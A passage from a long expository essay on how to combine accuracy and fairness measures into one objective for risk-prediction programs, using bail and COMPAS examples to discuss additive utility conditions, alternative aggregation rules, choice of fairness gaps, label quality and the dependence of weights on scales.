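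With only error and one gap, there is no third measure to vary, so the condition reduces to the undemanding one of preferring a smaller gap at every error. Abdellaoui and Gonzales (2013), in *Multiattribute Utility Theory*, use a graph to explain why this does not guarantee a sum. The graph plots the overall rating against the error, with a separate curve for each gap. The rating is a sum exactly when each curve is a vertical shift of the others. Preferring a smaller gap at every error only stops the curves from crossing, so the distance between them can still vary with the error. With three or more measures, the conditions on trade-offs rule out this variation.

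Two measures therefore need a further test, called the Thomsen condition. Suppose the designer reports two ties:

- 14% error with a 10-point gap is as good as 15% error with a 5-point gap.
- 15% error with a 15-point gap is as good as 17% error with a 10-point gap.

If the ranking is a sum, the first tie means that cutting the gap from 10 points to 5 makes up for an increase in error from 14% to 15%. The second means that cutting the gap from 15 to 10 makes up for an increase from 15% to 17%. Together, the two ties imply that cutting the gap from 15 to 5 makes up for an increase from 14% to 17%. If the designer would accept at most 16% error for that cut, a sum would have to treat 16% and 17% error as equally bad, so no sum that penalises every increase in error fits these answers.

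The theorems assume that the designer can find exact ties and, like Kinney's, that the designer can rate imaginary programs. Abdellaoui and Gonzales reply that the relevant outcomes are the ones a decision-maker can imagine. That is often reasonable, but a designer may answer less reliably about impossible programs than about real ones.

### Tossing a coin between programs

The coin tosses used above to prove Harsanyi's theorem can also test whether a sum fits the designer's trade-offs under risk. The first toss gives either 10% error with a 5-point gap or 20% error with a 15-point gap, and the second swaps the gaps. A sum fits if the designer is indifferent between these two tosses and between every other pair built the same way, a condition called additive independence. Peter Fishburn studied such conditions in 1965, and Keeney and Howard Raiffa later made them a standard part of decision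 analysis.

Consider a designer who thinks that unfairness matters more when accuracy is poor. Let u₁ be 1 at 10% error and 0 at 20%, let u₂ be 1 at a 5-point gap and 0 at a 15-point gap, and let the designer's rating be

Overall = 0.8u₁ + 0.6u₂ − 0.4u₁u₂

Cutting the gap from 15 points to 5 adds 0.6 to the rating at 20% error but only 0.2 at 10% error. The first toss has an expected rating of 0.5, the average of 1 for the best program and 0 for the worst. The second has an expected rating of 0.7, the average of 0.8 and 0.6. This designer therefore prefers the second toss, but any weighted sum gives both tosses the same expected rating, whatever its utility curves.

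The same designer passes the test for known scores. The rating can be rewritten as

1 − (5/6) × Overall = (1 − 2u₁/3)(1 − u₂/2)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so if the court knows each program's error and gap, −ln(1 − 2u₁/3) − ln(1 − u₂/2) ranks the programs exactly as the original formula does. Transforming each utility separately is therefore enough in that case, but not when the court is uncertain about the error and gap. For example, a change in the mix of defendants might make both measures worse at once. The expected value of a weighted sum depends only on the separate probabilities of each error and each gap, so it includes no extra penalty for this risk, but this designer would want one.

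*Graphical Models for Preference and Utility* (2013) gives a similar example in which a person's attitude to gambles on health does not depend on their wealth, but the person still cares which level of health comes with which level of wealth. The first property, called utility independence, is weaker than additive independence and often more plausible.

A designer can check it by fixing the gap and asking which certain error would be as good as a coin toss between 10% and 20%. Abdellaoui and Gonzales suggest repeating the question at three equally spaced levels of the other measure. If the answer is about 16% each time, the designer's attitude to gambles on error does not depend on the gap. If gambles on the gap pass the same check, the rating must have the form

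Overall = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + k × k₁k₂u₁u₂

where the utilities and the overall rating run from 0 to 1. The constant k measures the interaction, and k = 0 gives a sum.

Two more questions determine k. In the first, the designer compares a program that has the best error and the worst gap with a gamble between a program that is best on both measures and one that is worst on both. k₁ is the chance of getting the best program at which the designer finds the two options equally good. The same question about a program with the worst error and the best gap gives k₂. The designer above would answer 80% and 60%. The rating is a sum only if the two answers add up to 100%. If they add up to more, as here, k is negative and the measures are partial substitutes. If they add up to less, the measures are complements, as with the weights of 0.5 and 0.1 in the earlier objective.

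Some evidence suggests that people without mathematical training can answer such questions. Keeney interviewed the nurse who ordered blood for a hospital in Cambridge, Massachusetts. She had to balance the percentage of requested blood that was unavailable against the percentage of blood that went out of date before use. Keeney checked utility independence with her and built a utility function that seemed to represent her preferences reasonably well. He also describes a study in which twenty US Air Force pilots judged the safety of landings from cloud ceiling, visibility and remaining fuel. The analysts used a formula with interactions, compared its predictions with each pilot's choices in forty pairs of cases, and found the results satisfactory. Neither study concerned fairness, where a designer may find the questions harder.

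A designer can also fail the coin-toss test because they distort probabilities, which Abdellaoui and Gonzales report people tend to do when choosing between simple gambles. The first toss offers the best and the worst program, so its outcomes are further apart than the second's. Someone who treats an even chance of the better outcome as if it were 40% will prefer the second toss, even if their utilities add. The designer can cross-check the result with two trade-off judgements. *A simple trade-off condition for additive multiattribute utility* (1997) shows that these can replace the lottery test for any number of measures, once the designer accepts the multiplicative form.

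### One exchange rate at every level

A designer can test the linear score by asking how much extra error they would accept for the same cut in the gap at different starting points. Suppose they would accept 0.7 points of error for a cut from 20 points to 15, but only 0.1 points for a cut from 5 to zero. The first answer implies λ = 0.14 and the second λ = 0.02, so no single weight on the raw gap fits both.

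Squaring the gap, as in the earlier example of a curved utility, solves the problem. The score

error + 0.4 × gap²

charges 0.4 × (0.20² − 0.15²) = 0.007 for the first five points and 0.4 × 0.05² = 0.001 for the last five, which matches both answers. This score is still additive under risk if the designer is indifferent in the coin-toss test and the squared gap also describes the designer's attitude to gambles.

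Counting every percentage point equally is easier to justify for error than for the gap. In a court with 10,000 defendants, each extra point of error means another 100 wrong predictions, and a designer may reasonably think the last hundred are as bad as the first. The gap is a difference between two rates, so there is no similar reason to count each of its points equally.

In Kinney's own application to COMPAS, the exchange rate varies because he gives each measure a utility equal to 1 divided by its absolute value. Cutting the false negative gap from 5 points to 4 is then worth about ten times as much as cutting it from 14.5 to 13.5. The designer with the squared gap would value the second cut more. Both objectives are weighted sums in Kinney's sense, although his gives priority to reducing small gaps and the designer's to reducing large ones.

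Toolkits such as Fairlearn and AIF360 use a linear penalty for the amount by which a model misses the fairness condition. A linear penalty can still be a reasonable approximation over a narrow range. For gaps between 5 and 7 points, the exchange rate implied by 0.4 × gap² rises only from 0.04 to 0.056. The approximation is poor if the candidate models' gaps run from zero to 20 points.

A constant exchange rate doesn't guarantee indifference in the coin-toss test. Someone could rank known programs by error + 0.08 × gap and still dread a very bad score enough to prefer the second toss. But if a designer passes both tests, the linear score is also the right objective for lotteries.

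### Floors, constraints and absolute priority

Some designers want fairness to reach a minimum standard and care less about what happens beyond it. The four-fifths rule in US hiring guidelines, for example, treats a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. (Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the government was close to withdrawing the guidelines.) Suppose an employer ranks every program that meets this standard above every program that doesn't, and otherwise cares only about accuracy. The employer would give up any amount of accuracy to raise the ratio of selection rates from 0.78 to 0.81, but none to raise it from 0.81 to 0.95.

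No weight on the raw ratio can represent this view, but a nonlinear utility of the ratio can. If accuracy contributes between 0 and 1 to the rating and a ratio below 0.8 subtracts 2, every program that meets the standard outranks every program that fails it. Kinney requires utilities to rise strictly with the measure, so the utility cannot be flat on either side of 0.8, but a very slight upward slope on each side would meet his requirement.

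The penalty also determines how much the accuracy term must rise to offset a higher risk of failing the standard. With a penalty of 2, the employer would accept an extra 2% chance of failure for any gain above 0.04. An employer who finds this too permissive can use a larger penalty.

A step does not work for an employer who would withdraw any program that failed the standard, because the accuracy of a failing program doesn't matter to this employer. Suppose one coin toss gives either a passing program with 90% accuracy or a failing one with 80%, while another gives either a passing program with 80% accuracy or a failing one with 90%. Both tosses have the same chance of each accuracy and the same chance of failure, so every sum of separate utilities for accuracy and fairness rates them equally. The employer prefers the first toss because its passing program is more accurate. When programs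 are certain to pass or fail, the step still selects the right one.

A designer can also treat fairness as a constraint, maximising some benefit while requiring a fairness score to stay above a bound (Chen and Hooker, *A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model*, 2021). In *Fairness through Optimization* (2021), Chen and Hooker point out that the designer can put such a constraint into the objective by penalising violations. They also object that a constraint by itself gives no principled way to balance fairness against efficiency. With a limit of 5 points on the gap, a program with a 4.9-point gap and 25% error beats one with a 5.1-point gap and 10% error. A designer who finds this absurd would do better with a steep but continuous penalty.

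Absolute priority for fairness is more extreme. A designer with this view always prefers the program with the smaller gap and uses error only to break ties. This is called a lexical order. The designer would choose the equalised bail program, with no gap and 20% error, over a program with a 0.1-point gap and 14% error. In a court with 10,000 defendants, that choice would cause 600 more wrong predictions.

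If error and gap can take any value in a continuous range, no numerical rating can represent this order, whether or not the rating is a sum. For each gap, the rating at 10% error would have to be higher than the rating at 20% error, leaving an interval between them. The intervals for different gaps could not overlap, because any program with a smaller gap must outrank any program with a larger one. Each interval contains a fraction, so every possible gap would have its own fraction, which is impossible because a continuous range contains more values than there are fractions.

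A rating becomes possible if the court rounds gaps to the nearest 0.1 points. Then λ = 1,001 ranks programs lexically when their error and gap are known, because even the smallest difference in gap outweighs 100 points of error. But a designer who insists on absolute priority would refuse a one-in-a-million chance of a 0.1-point larger gap in exchange for 0.001 points less error, even though that trade improves the objective.

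### The worst-scoring measure and programs that resist comparison

Another designer might rate a program by its worst score, believing that excellent accuracy cannot make up for serious unfairness, or the reverse. If the utilities are 0.5 for error and 0.3 for the gap, raising the utility for error to 0.9 leaves the rating at 0.3. But if the gap's utility were 0.95, the same improvement would raise the rating from 0.5 to 0.9. A sum with positive weights rewards the improvement equally in both cases, so this designer's view fails the test for known scores even with only two measures.

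Transforming the utilities before adding them can bring the sum's ranking close to that of the worst-score rule. Suppose one program has utilities of 0.5 and 0.5 and another has 0.9 and 0.4. The second has the higher simple sum, 1.3 to 1.0, but the first ranks higher under the worst-score rule because its lowest utility is 0.5 rather than 0.4. If we replace each utility u by −1/u³, the totals become −16 and about −17, so the first also has the higher sum. For any finite list of programs with positive utilities, a high enough power gives the same ranking as the worst-score rule wherever the worst scores differ. Where they are equal, the sum uses the other measure to break the tie, which few designers would mind.

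Incomparability is harder to handle. A designer may be unable to say whether the original bail program (14% error, 15-point gap) is better than the equalised one (20% error, no gap). The two may be equally good, which a small improvement can test. If so, an otherwise identical version of the original program with 13.9% error must be better than the equalised one. If the designer still can't say which is better, the original and equalised programs are incomparable. As Abdellaoui and Gonzales note, any utility function requires a complete ranking, because one of any two numbers is at least as large as the other.

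A range of weights can solve this, although no utility curve can. Suppose the designer considers every λ from 0.1 to 0.6 reasonable, and calls one program better only if it has a lower score at all of them. One of these two programs has the lower score when λ is below 0.4 and the other when it is above, so neither is better. Reducing the error to 13.9% moves the switch to about 0.407, which is still within the range, so the programs remain incomparable. The designer still uses a weighted sum for each λ in the range, but no longer assumes that one of them must be correct. The drawback is that the court may need some other way to choose between the programs.

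In *Formalising trade-offs beyond algorithmic fairness* (2020), Lee, Floridi and Singh object more broadly that mathematical definitions of fairness often bear little resemblance to fairness in real situations, which depends heavily on context. They propose "key ethics indicators" to check whether an algorithm fits the decision-maker's values. If the considerations these definitions leave out can be measured, a designer can add them to the list of measures and run the same tests, but changing the formula that combines the existing measures won't account for considerations that can't be measured.

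### Objectives of other forms

A designer whose answers fail a test can choose an objective that fits them better. In this table, u₁ is the utility of the error and u₂ is the utility of the gap.

| Objective | Formula or rule | What the designer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative utility | k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + k × k₁k₂u₁u₂ | A fixed value for each improvement, whatever the other measure |
| Minimum | min(u₁, u₂) | Credit for improving the better-scoring measure |
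| Nash product | u₁ × u₂ | Freedom to move the zero point of a utility |
| Power mean | (w₁u₁ᵖ + w₂u₂ᵖ)^(1/p) | Separate scales for the measures, and an easily explained parameter |
| Lexical order | Smaller gap first, then smaller error | Any influence of accuracy except in ties |
| Threshold, then sum | w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ if the gap is at most t; otherwise reject | Any trade-off across the threshold |

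Keeney shows that with three or more measures, suitable independence conditions leave only the additive and multiplicative forms, and that both require the designer to supply one utility curve and one constant for each measure. The multiplicative form therefore requires no extra questions, and k comes out as zero if a sum fits the designer's trade-offs.

The Nash product takes its name from John Nash's theory of bargaining. Zhao, Xu and Luo (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization*, defend it for cases in which several parties judge the same set of solutions. The arithmetic mean gives the same score to utilities of 0.5 and 0.5 as to 0.9 and 0.1, while multiplying them gives 0.25 and 0.09. They also compare the product with the minimum, which can ignore an improvement for one party, and with inequality indices, which can fall when one party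 gains and nobody loses. The product avoids both problems if all the utilities are positive.

This is a good argument against averaging those particular utilities, but not against sums in general. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so ln u₁ + ln u₂ ranks programs with known utilities exactly as the product does, with the same preference for balance. The two differ only for lotteries, which the expected product and the expected sum of logarithms can rank differently.

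The product has an advantage over a sum of the original utilities, because doubling all of one measure's utilities does not change how the product ranks programs. However, moving the zero point can change the ranking. A program with utilities of 0.5 and 0.5 has a product of 0.25, so it ranks below a program with utilities of 0.9 and 0.3, whose product is 0.27. If we subtract 0.2 from every utility, the products become 0.09 and 0.07, and the first program ranks higher. A designer who uses the product therefore needs a reason for where zero is set, such as that a program becomes worthless at that level.

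The power mean includes several of these rules. It is the ordinary weighted average at p = 1, approaches the weighted geometric mean as p approaches zero, and approaches the minimum as p approaches negative infinity. With equal weights, the geometric mean ranks programs in the same order as the Nash product. Cousins, in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (2021), derives this family from axioms about combining the utilities of groups of people. One axiom, a version of preferential independence, requires that if a group has the same utility under two options, the size of that utility doesn't affect which option is better. Together with four other axioms, including continuity and independence from a common change of scale, it implies that options are ranked by a sum of logarithms or powers of the utilities. Two further axioms fix the scale and give the power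 mean.

The axioms also treat the inputs as interchangeable apart from their weights. This is reasonable when the inputs are the same kind of utility for different groups, but error and gap need a common scale before they can be compared. Cousins applies the theory to groups' losses, where higher values are worse and values of p above 1 put more emphasis on the worst-off groups. In an experiment on predicting who earns at least $50,000 a year, raising p from 1 to 32 generally increased the training loss for the white and Asian groups and reduced it for the others. Raising p also increased overfitting, especially in small groups, so some of the improvement in training did not carry over to new data.

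The geometric mean is very sensitive to measurement error when a utility is near zero. If one utility is 0.9 and the other rises from 0.001 to 0.004, the score doubles from 0.03 to 0.06, although the change of 0.003 may be only sampling noise. Cousins shows that this sensitivity makes such scores hard to estimate from samples. The parameter p is also hard to interpret. Chen and Hooker write in their guide that it is unclear how to interpret α in practice in alpha fairness, the same family with α = 1 − p. A designer can explain λ as the error acceptable for a smaller gap, but p = −3 has no equally simple explanation.

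The guide also describes threshold rules that combine a sum with concern for the worst-off. One maximises total utility until inequality becomes too great, then gives priority to the worst-off. A parameter Δ sets how far above the lowest utility someone can be before further gains to them stop counting. Δ is easier to discuss than α because it is in the same units as utility. However, the fairness part of the rule depends only on the worst-off person. If the rule were applied to measures instead of people, it would have the same limitation as the minimum and would also need a common scale.

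None of the formulas in the table fits the designer who preferred P to Q but S to R, unless a threshold happens to fall in the right place. The two gaps interact with each other, while the error may not interact with either. *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models* (2016) studies objectives that add terms for small groups of measures, which suits this case:

Overall = f(error) + h(false positive gap, false negative gap)

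The function h can make a false positive gap count for more when the false negative gap is large. The paper also proves that if an objective with interactions between pairs of measures never falls when a measure improves, the designer can write it as a sum of terms that also never fall. Using h requires asking the designer more questions, because with five levels of each gap, h needs 25 values, while separate utilities need ten.

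## Choosing the measures and setting their scales

All of these formulas require the designer to choose a list of measures. Kinney cites a catalogue of eighteen fairness metrics covering thirty-nine notions of fairness, and there are infinitely many strictly proper scoring rules for accuracy. If a gap has a positive weight in the sum, shrinking it always improves the rating when the other measures stay the same. The designer should therefore include a gap only if a smaller one would always be better, other things being equal.

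### Gaps in a fair system

Many common gaps seem to fail this test. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) considers eleven criteria that require some statistic, such as the false positive rate, to be the same in every group. He argues that a perfectly fair program can violate all of them except calibration within groups, even when base rates are equal.

In his example, people receive coins at random and then go at random to one of two rooms. Each coin's label gives its chance of landing heads. The program uses that chance as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 50%. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

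| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of heads | 75% for 12 people, 12.5% for 8 | 60% for 10 people, 40% for 10 |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Error | 20% | 40% |

The program takes no account of the room, and no other program would predict as well on average. It makes more mistakes in room B only because the coins there are closer to fair.

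A designer who puts the false negative gap into the objective may not prefer the program that scores best. Predicting tails for four of the people in room A with 75% coins would miss three more heads and get one more tails right. This would make the false negative rate 40% in both rooms and raise the overall error from 30% to 35%. If the score is error + λ × gap, this program has the better score at any λ above about 0.17, although it helps nobody in room B and treats people with identical coins differently. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, are similarly sceptical of these criteria and interpret the incompatibility theorems as conflicts between flawed criteria rather than limits on fair machine learning.

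In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) reply that the example covers only an unusual kind of prediction. A coin's chance of landing heads is a fact about that coin, and anyone can measure it by tossing the coin many times. A court can't repeatedly release the same defendant to measure the risk, so a risk program has to rely on the records of other people who resemble the defendant. Viganò and colleagues argue that people have a right to be treated as individuals, although other considerations can outweigh it, and that predictions from other people's data may infringe it. Such predictions might then be fair only if they meet further conditions, such as equal error rates.

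However, Hedden also gives a version without coins, in which a calibrated program predicts reoffending for defendants who are randomly assigned to two rooms. Error rates may differ between the rooms, but this doesn't seem to treat anyone unfairly because of their room. Such a program would normally learn from other people's records, so the distinction between coins and people can't explain why the difference in error rates is harmless. A better explanation is that the rooms are arbitrary. Race is different because it affects how people live and what their records contain, and Hedden accepts that his example leaves this out.

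A gap between racial groups may be a sign of unfairness even if the gap is not unfair in itself. Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, defends this view of all the statistical criteria. The strength of the evidence depends on the system and on what people know about its setting. Fleisher also distinguishes between using a criterion to evaluate a finished system and using it to constrain training, and argues that the latter assumes a system is fair once it meets the criterion.

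If a gap is only evidence of a fault, giving it a weight risks removing the evidence without correcting the fault. Suppose group A has more false positives because its records contain many old arrests that are poor predictors of future behaviour. Raising the threshold for group A would shrink the gap, but the program would still give those arrests too much importance and rank members of group A in the wrong order.

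Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that the statistical properties of algorithms have "at best a nebulous relationship with real-world outcomes for people". He points out that people could still object to jailing defendants for crimes they might commit in future even if COMPAS had shown no racial disparity. He adds that vendors of hiring tools advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as he knows none has allowed an independent audit of whether the product predicts job performance. One tool that rates video interviews gave much higher scores to the same video after someone digitally added a bookshelf or glasses.

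A tool that scored applicants at random would on average have no gap in selection rates or error rates, so these measures can't show that it is useless. An accuracy term could, if the designer had a good measure of job performance. Narayanan describes another harm, that employers mostly use such tools for low-paid jobs, so the burden of satisfying them falls on poorer applicants. Accuracy would not capture this harm, and fairness measures usually don't either, because they cover a single system and do not record who is subject to it.

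Narayanan's conclusion that fairness metrics are at best diagnostics and should never be constraints is too strong if a designer can name the harm that a gap represents. Hedden himself thinks there is sometimes good reason to modify a fair algorithm to reduce harm to a disadvantaged group. In the bail example, harmless defendants in group A go to jail more often than those in group B, and a court may want to reduce that difference whatever its cause. The weight on the gap should depend on how bad this harm is. If a high-risk flag led only to an extra reminder about the court date, the same gap should get a much smaller weight, or none.

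### What the label records

The accuracy term also needs scrutiny, because a program's error is the share of its predictions that disagree with a label in the data, and that label may be a poor proxy for what the designer wants to predict. *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI* (Cofone, 2025) gives the example of courts that want to know who will reoffend but have data only on who was rearrested. Employers want to know who will be a good employee, but often have data only on whom they hired before. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) calls these unobservable qualities the "construct space" and shows that any guarantee of fairness requires assumptions about how they relate to the program's decisions.

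Cofone cites a meta-analysis which found that police are consistently more likely to arrest Black suspects than white ones. Some criminologists estimate that Black suspects are more than twice as likely to be arrested, while others find a smaller difference. To see how this could affect an objective, suppose that 30% of the people in each of two equally large groups reoffend, and that police arrest 80% of the reoffenders in group A but only 40% in group B. Nobody else is arrested. Here is how two imaginary programs would score.

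| Program | Error against rearrest | Largest error-rate gap against rearrest | Error against reoffending | Largest error-rate gap against reoffending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts reoffending perfectly | 12% | 12.6 points | 0 | 0 |
| Predicts rearrest perfectly | 0 | 0 | 12% | 40 points |

If the court uses rearrest as the label, the program that predicts rearrest has a perfect score at every λ. But it misses 20% of the reoffenders in group A and 60% in group B. Raising λ can't correct this, because the court calculates both the error and the gap from the same faulty label.

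The selection rate is an exception, since it doesn't use a label. The program that predicts rearrest flags 24% of group A and 12% of group B, while the one that predicts reoffending flags 30% of each. A court that doubts its label therefore has some reason to look at selection rates. But equal selection rates are the right target only if the groups reoffend at similar rates, and the court can't establish that from the arrest data alone.

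Cofone concludes that there is no general trade-off between fairness and accuracy, because a fairer program may be more accurate about what matters. This is right about the true outcome, and the table gives an example. But the court still needs weights, because even with the best label available, the program with the smaller gap may make more mistakes.

The label that most closely matches the outcome of interest may have too little data to be the best choice. For example, an employer could train a tool on past hires for one job, which are relevant but few, or on hires across the whole company, which are plentiful but less relevant. Cofone describes this as a trade-off between how well a model predicts its label and how reliable the label is as a proxy. Changing the weight on the fairness gap can't resolve this trade-off.

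### Counting one concern twice

Cofone also argues that some fairness measures already include accuracy. He thinks equalised odds, for example, can't conflict with accuracy because it compares error rates between groups. The two measures do overlap, since both count wrong predictions, but there is still a trade-off. Error rates can be equal without being low, and the equalised bail program makes more mistakes than the original.

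Overlapping measures can give a concern more weight than the designer intended. The simplest case is an objective that includes both the gap in false negative rates and the gap in true positive rates. The true positive rate is 1 minus the false negative rate, so the two gaps are always the same size. Putting a weight of 0.08 on each is the same as putting 0.16 on one of them.

Partial overlap between measures is harder to notice. Suppose the court puts a weight of 0.08 on the gap in false positive rates and another 0.08 on the gap in selection rates. Half of group A will not reoffend, so lowering its false positive rate by one point also lowers its selection rate by half a point. Both gaps shrink, which adds 0.12 points to the score instead of the 0.08 from the first gap alone. In group B, 80% of people will not reoffend, so raising the false positive rate by one point raises the selection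 rate by 0.8 points and adds 0.144 to the score. Including the second gap therefore increases the reward for flagging more people in group B who will not reoffend by more than it increases the reward for flagging fewer such people in group A, and the court may not have wanted either increase.

Including both the false positive gap and the selection gap is reasonable if there is a separate reason for each. To check, the designer can ask whether the selection gap would still matter if the false positive gap were zero. It would still matter to a court that thinks proportional detention is important in itself. If the selection gap is included only as another sign of the same problem, the court should drop it or divide one weight between the two gaps.

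In his COMPAS example, Kinney uses two measures of accuracy, the Brier score and the logarithmic score, and one of fairness. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. Both accuracy measures assess the same forecasts against the same outcomes. Giving all three measures equal weight puts two thirds of the weight on accuracy, even if the designer meant to treat accuracy and fairness equally.

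The logarithmic score is far more sensitive than the Brier score to extreme overconfidence, so a designer who is especially worried about that might be justified in using both. If a forecast gives a 99% chance of reoffending to someone who does not reoffend, its Brier score is −1.96 and its logarithmic score is −4.6. At 99.99%, the Brier score is about −2.0 and the logarithmic score is −9.2.

### A weight needs a scale

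Even with a good list of measures, a weight of 0.08 on the gap has no definite meaning until the designer chooses the gap's units. With the gap written as a fraction, the original program scores 0.152 and the equalised one 0.20, so the original wins. Suppose a new analyst instead records the gap as the number of extra wrong flags per ten harmless defendants, so that 0.15 becomes 1.5. If the weight stays at 0.08, the original program scores 0.14 + 0.08 × 1.5 = 0.26 and the equalised one wins, although neither program has changed. Dividing the weight by ten, to 0.008, restores the old scores.

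Multiplying any measure m by a positive number c and dividing its weight w by c leaves the weighted sum unchanged, because (w/c) × (c × m) = w × m. Saying that fairness is half as important as accuracy is therefore meaningless until both have a scale. A statement that includes units, such as "a 10-point cut in the gap is worth 0.8 points of error", does have a meaning.

*Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* (Hedden and Nebel, 2024) discusses a more general problem that arises when measures have different kinds of scale.

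| Scale | What the numbers mean | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Only the order | Judges' ranking of programs by how easy they are to understand |
| Interval | Ratios of differences, with no natural zero | Temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | Ratios, with a natural zero but no natural unit | Length |

Error and gap are percentages, which arguably also have a natural unit, but the utilities in Kinney's theorem have interval scales. Multiplying such a utility by a positive number or adding a constant to it doesn't change any choice between gambles on that measure.

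Hedden and Nebel present a theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya which seems to rule out combining such measures. The theorem assumes that the overall ranking must stay the same when the scale of one group of measures changes and the other scales don't. It also assumes that a program that is better on every measure is better overall, that tiny changes never cause sudden reversals, and that only the values of the measures matter. Under these assumptions, for any possible values of the measures, one group of measures determines the whole ranking and the rest don't count even as tie-breakers. The gap example suggests why, since a rule that trades error against the gap will usually give different answers when the numbers for the gap are ten times larger.

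Their solution is to distinguish a change of units from a change in the thing measured. If the numbers for an object's length double, either the object is twice as long or someone has switched from inches to half-inches. The overall ranking should stay the same after a switch of units, but it needn't after a real change. Khmelnitskaya's framework contains only the numbers, so it can't separate the two cases. Hedden and Nebel propose combining the quantities themselves, for example by dividing each by a chosen unit and adding the ratios. The court could use

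error ÷ (0.8 points) + gap ÷ (10 points)

This ranks programs in the same order as error + 0.08 × gap does, and the result is the same whether the analyst writes the gap as 0.15, 15% or 1.5 per ten.

Assigning numbers to an ordinal measure involves a value judgement. If judges have only ranked three programs by how easy they are to understand, the ranking doesn't show whether the second is nearly as clear as the first or nearly as obscure as the third. A designer who scores them 3, 2 and 1 has assumed that the gaps between programs are equal. It would be better to ask the judges how large the gaps are.

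### Normalising by a range

Designers often try to avoid the choice of units by converting every measure to a scale from 0 to 1. They can set the endpoints using either the full theoretical range or the range among the available models. Kinney similarly says that weights may have to prevent one utility from dominating another just because its range is wider.

If each measure is scaled by its theoretical range, adding new models can't change the ranking of the old ones, because the range stays the same. But the theoretical range may be much wider than the range that matters in practice. Error and gap can both run from 0 to 100% in theory, so equal weights imply λ = 1, even if no serious candidate has an error above 20%. The logarithmic score can't be scaled this way because it has no lowest value.

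The range among the available models is always relevant to the current choice, but it depends on which models are on the list. Suppose the court adds a compromise program to the original and equalised ones. It rescales each measure so that the best value on the list is 0 and the worst is 1, then adds the two with equal weights. The last two columns give the totals before and after somebody adds a poor program to the list, and lower totals are better.

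| Program | Error | Gap | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14% | 15 points | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Compromise | 17% | 5 points | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| Equalised | 20% | 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Poor | 44% | 15 points | – | 2.00 |

At first the compromise program ranks first. When the poor program is added to the list, the equalised program ranks first instead, even though no sensible court would consider the poor one. In a court with 10,000 defendants, switching from the compromise program to the equalised one means 300 more wrong predictions.

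This happens because normalising has changed λ. With equal weights on the 0–1 scales, λ is the range of error divided by the range of the gap. At first, λ is 6 points divided by 15, or 0.4. The poor program widens the range of error to 30 points, which raises λ to 2, so the designer now accepts five times as much error for the same cut in the gap.

Replacing values with ranks leads to the same kind of reversal. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, studied this in HELM MMLU, a benchmark that tests language models on 57 subjects. For world history, they averaged each model's ranks on accuracy, speed and length of output. Among fifteen models, Claude-3-Opus placed ahead of GPT-3.5. They then added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all fifteen but faster than Claude-3-Opus and slower than GPT-3.5. Claude-3-Opus dropped a place on speed while GPT-3.5 kept its speed rank,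 so GPT-3.5 moved ahead overall. The researchers found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

To avoid reversals, the designer can choose fixed reference points before looking at the candidates, such as 14% and 20% for error and 0 and 15 points for the gap, and keep them when the list changes. A scale based on the available models is also safe if the designer resets the weights whenever the range changes. Swing weighting depends on this, because people set the weights by judging how much a move from the worst value to the best is worth.

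### Kinney's COMPAS calculation

Kinney's own example shows how easily scales can mislead. He uses 7,212 records from Broward County, Florida, which the news organisation ProPublica collected for its 2016 audit of COMPAS. COMPAS gives each defendant a whole-number score, which Kinney reads as a probability, so that a score of 7 means a 70% chance of reoffending. He treats a score of 10 as 99.99% and 0 as 0.01%.

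His fairness measure is minus the gap in false negative rates, which are nearly 44% for Black defendants and 29% for others. He appears to count not reoffending as the positive outcome, so his false negatives correspond to false positives in the bail example. With his utility of 1/|r| for a value r, COMPAS gets these figures.

| Measure | Value for COMPAS | Utility, 1/\|r\| |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | −0.459 | 2.18 |
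| Logarithmic score | −0.740 | 1.35 |
| Equal opportunity | −0.145 | 6.90 |

He then varies the three weights, keeping them positive and their sum equal to 1. COMPAS gets its highest overall rating when all the weight is on equal opportunity. Kinney finds this strange, since the audit made COMPAS famous for unfairness. He suggests that one possible response is to accept that COMPAS is "even more inaccurate than it is unfair".

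The numbers don't support that conclusion, because 6.90 and 2.18 are on unrelated scales. If Kinney had written the gap as 14.5 percentage points, its utility would have been 1/14.5, or 0.07, instead of 6.90, and COMPAS would have looked far more unfair than inaccurate. Some writers count only one of the two outcomes in the Brier score, which would have doubled the accuracy utility from 2.18 to 4.36.

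It is more informative to compare COMPAS with a forecast that gives everyone a 50% chance of reoffending, which has a Brier score of −0.5 and a logarithmic score of −0.693. COMPAS does slightly better than this forecast on the Brier score but worse on the logarithmic score. That may be due to Kinney's conversion of COMPAS scores into probabilities, since the scores need not be probabilities and the logarithmic score depends heavily on his choice of 99.99%.

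Kinney's other suggestion is to change the utility of the gap to ln(1/|r|), which punishes unfairness more strongly. This lowers the utility of COMPAS's gap from 6.90 to 1.93, below the 2.18 for its Brier score. COMPAS then gets its highest rating when all the weight is on the Brier score, as he wanted.

But the new utility punishes unfairness less. What matters for choosing a program is how much the utility changes when the gap does.

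| Change in the gap | Effect on 1/\|r\| | Effect on ln(1/\|r\|) |
|---|---|---|
| From 0.145 to 0.10 | +3.10 | +0.37 |
| From 0.145 to 0.20 | −1.90 | −0.32 |

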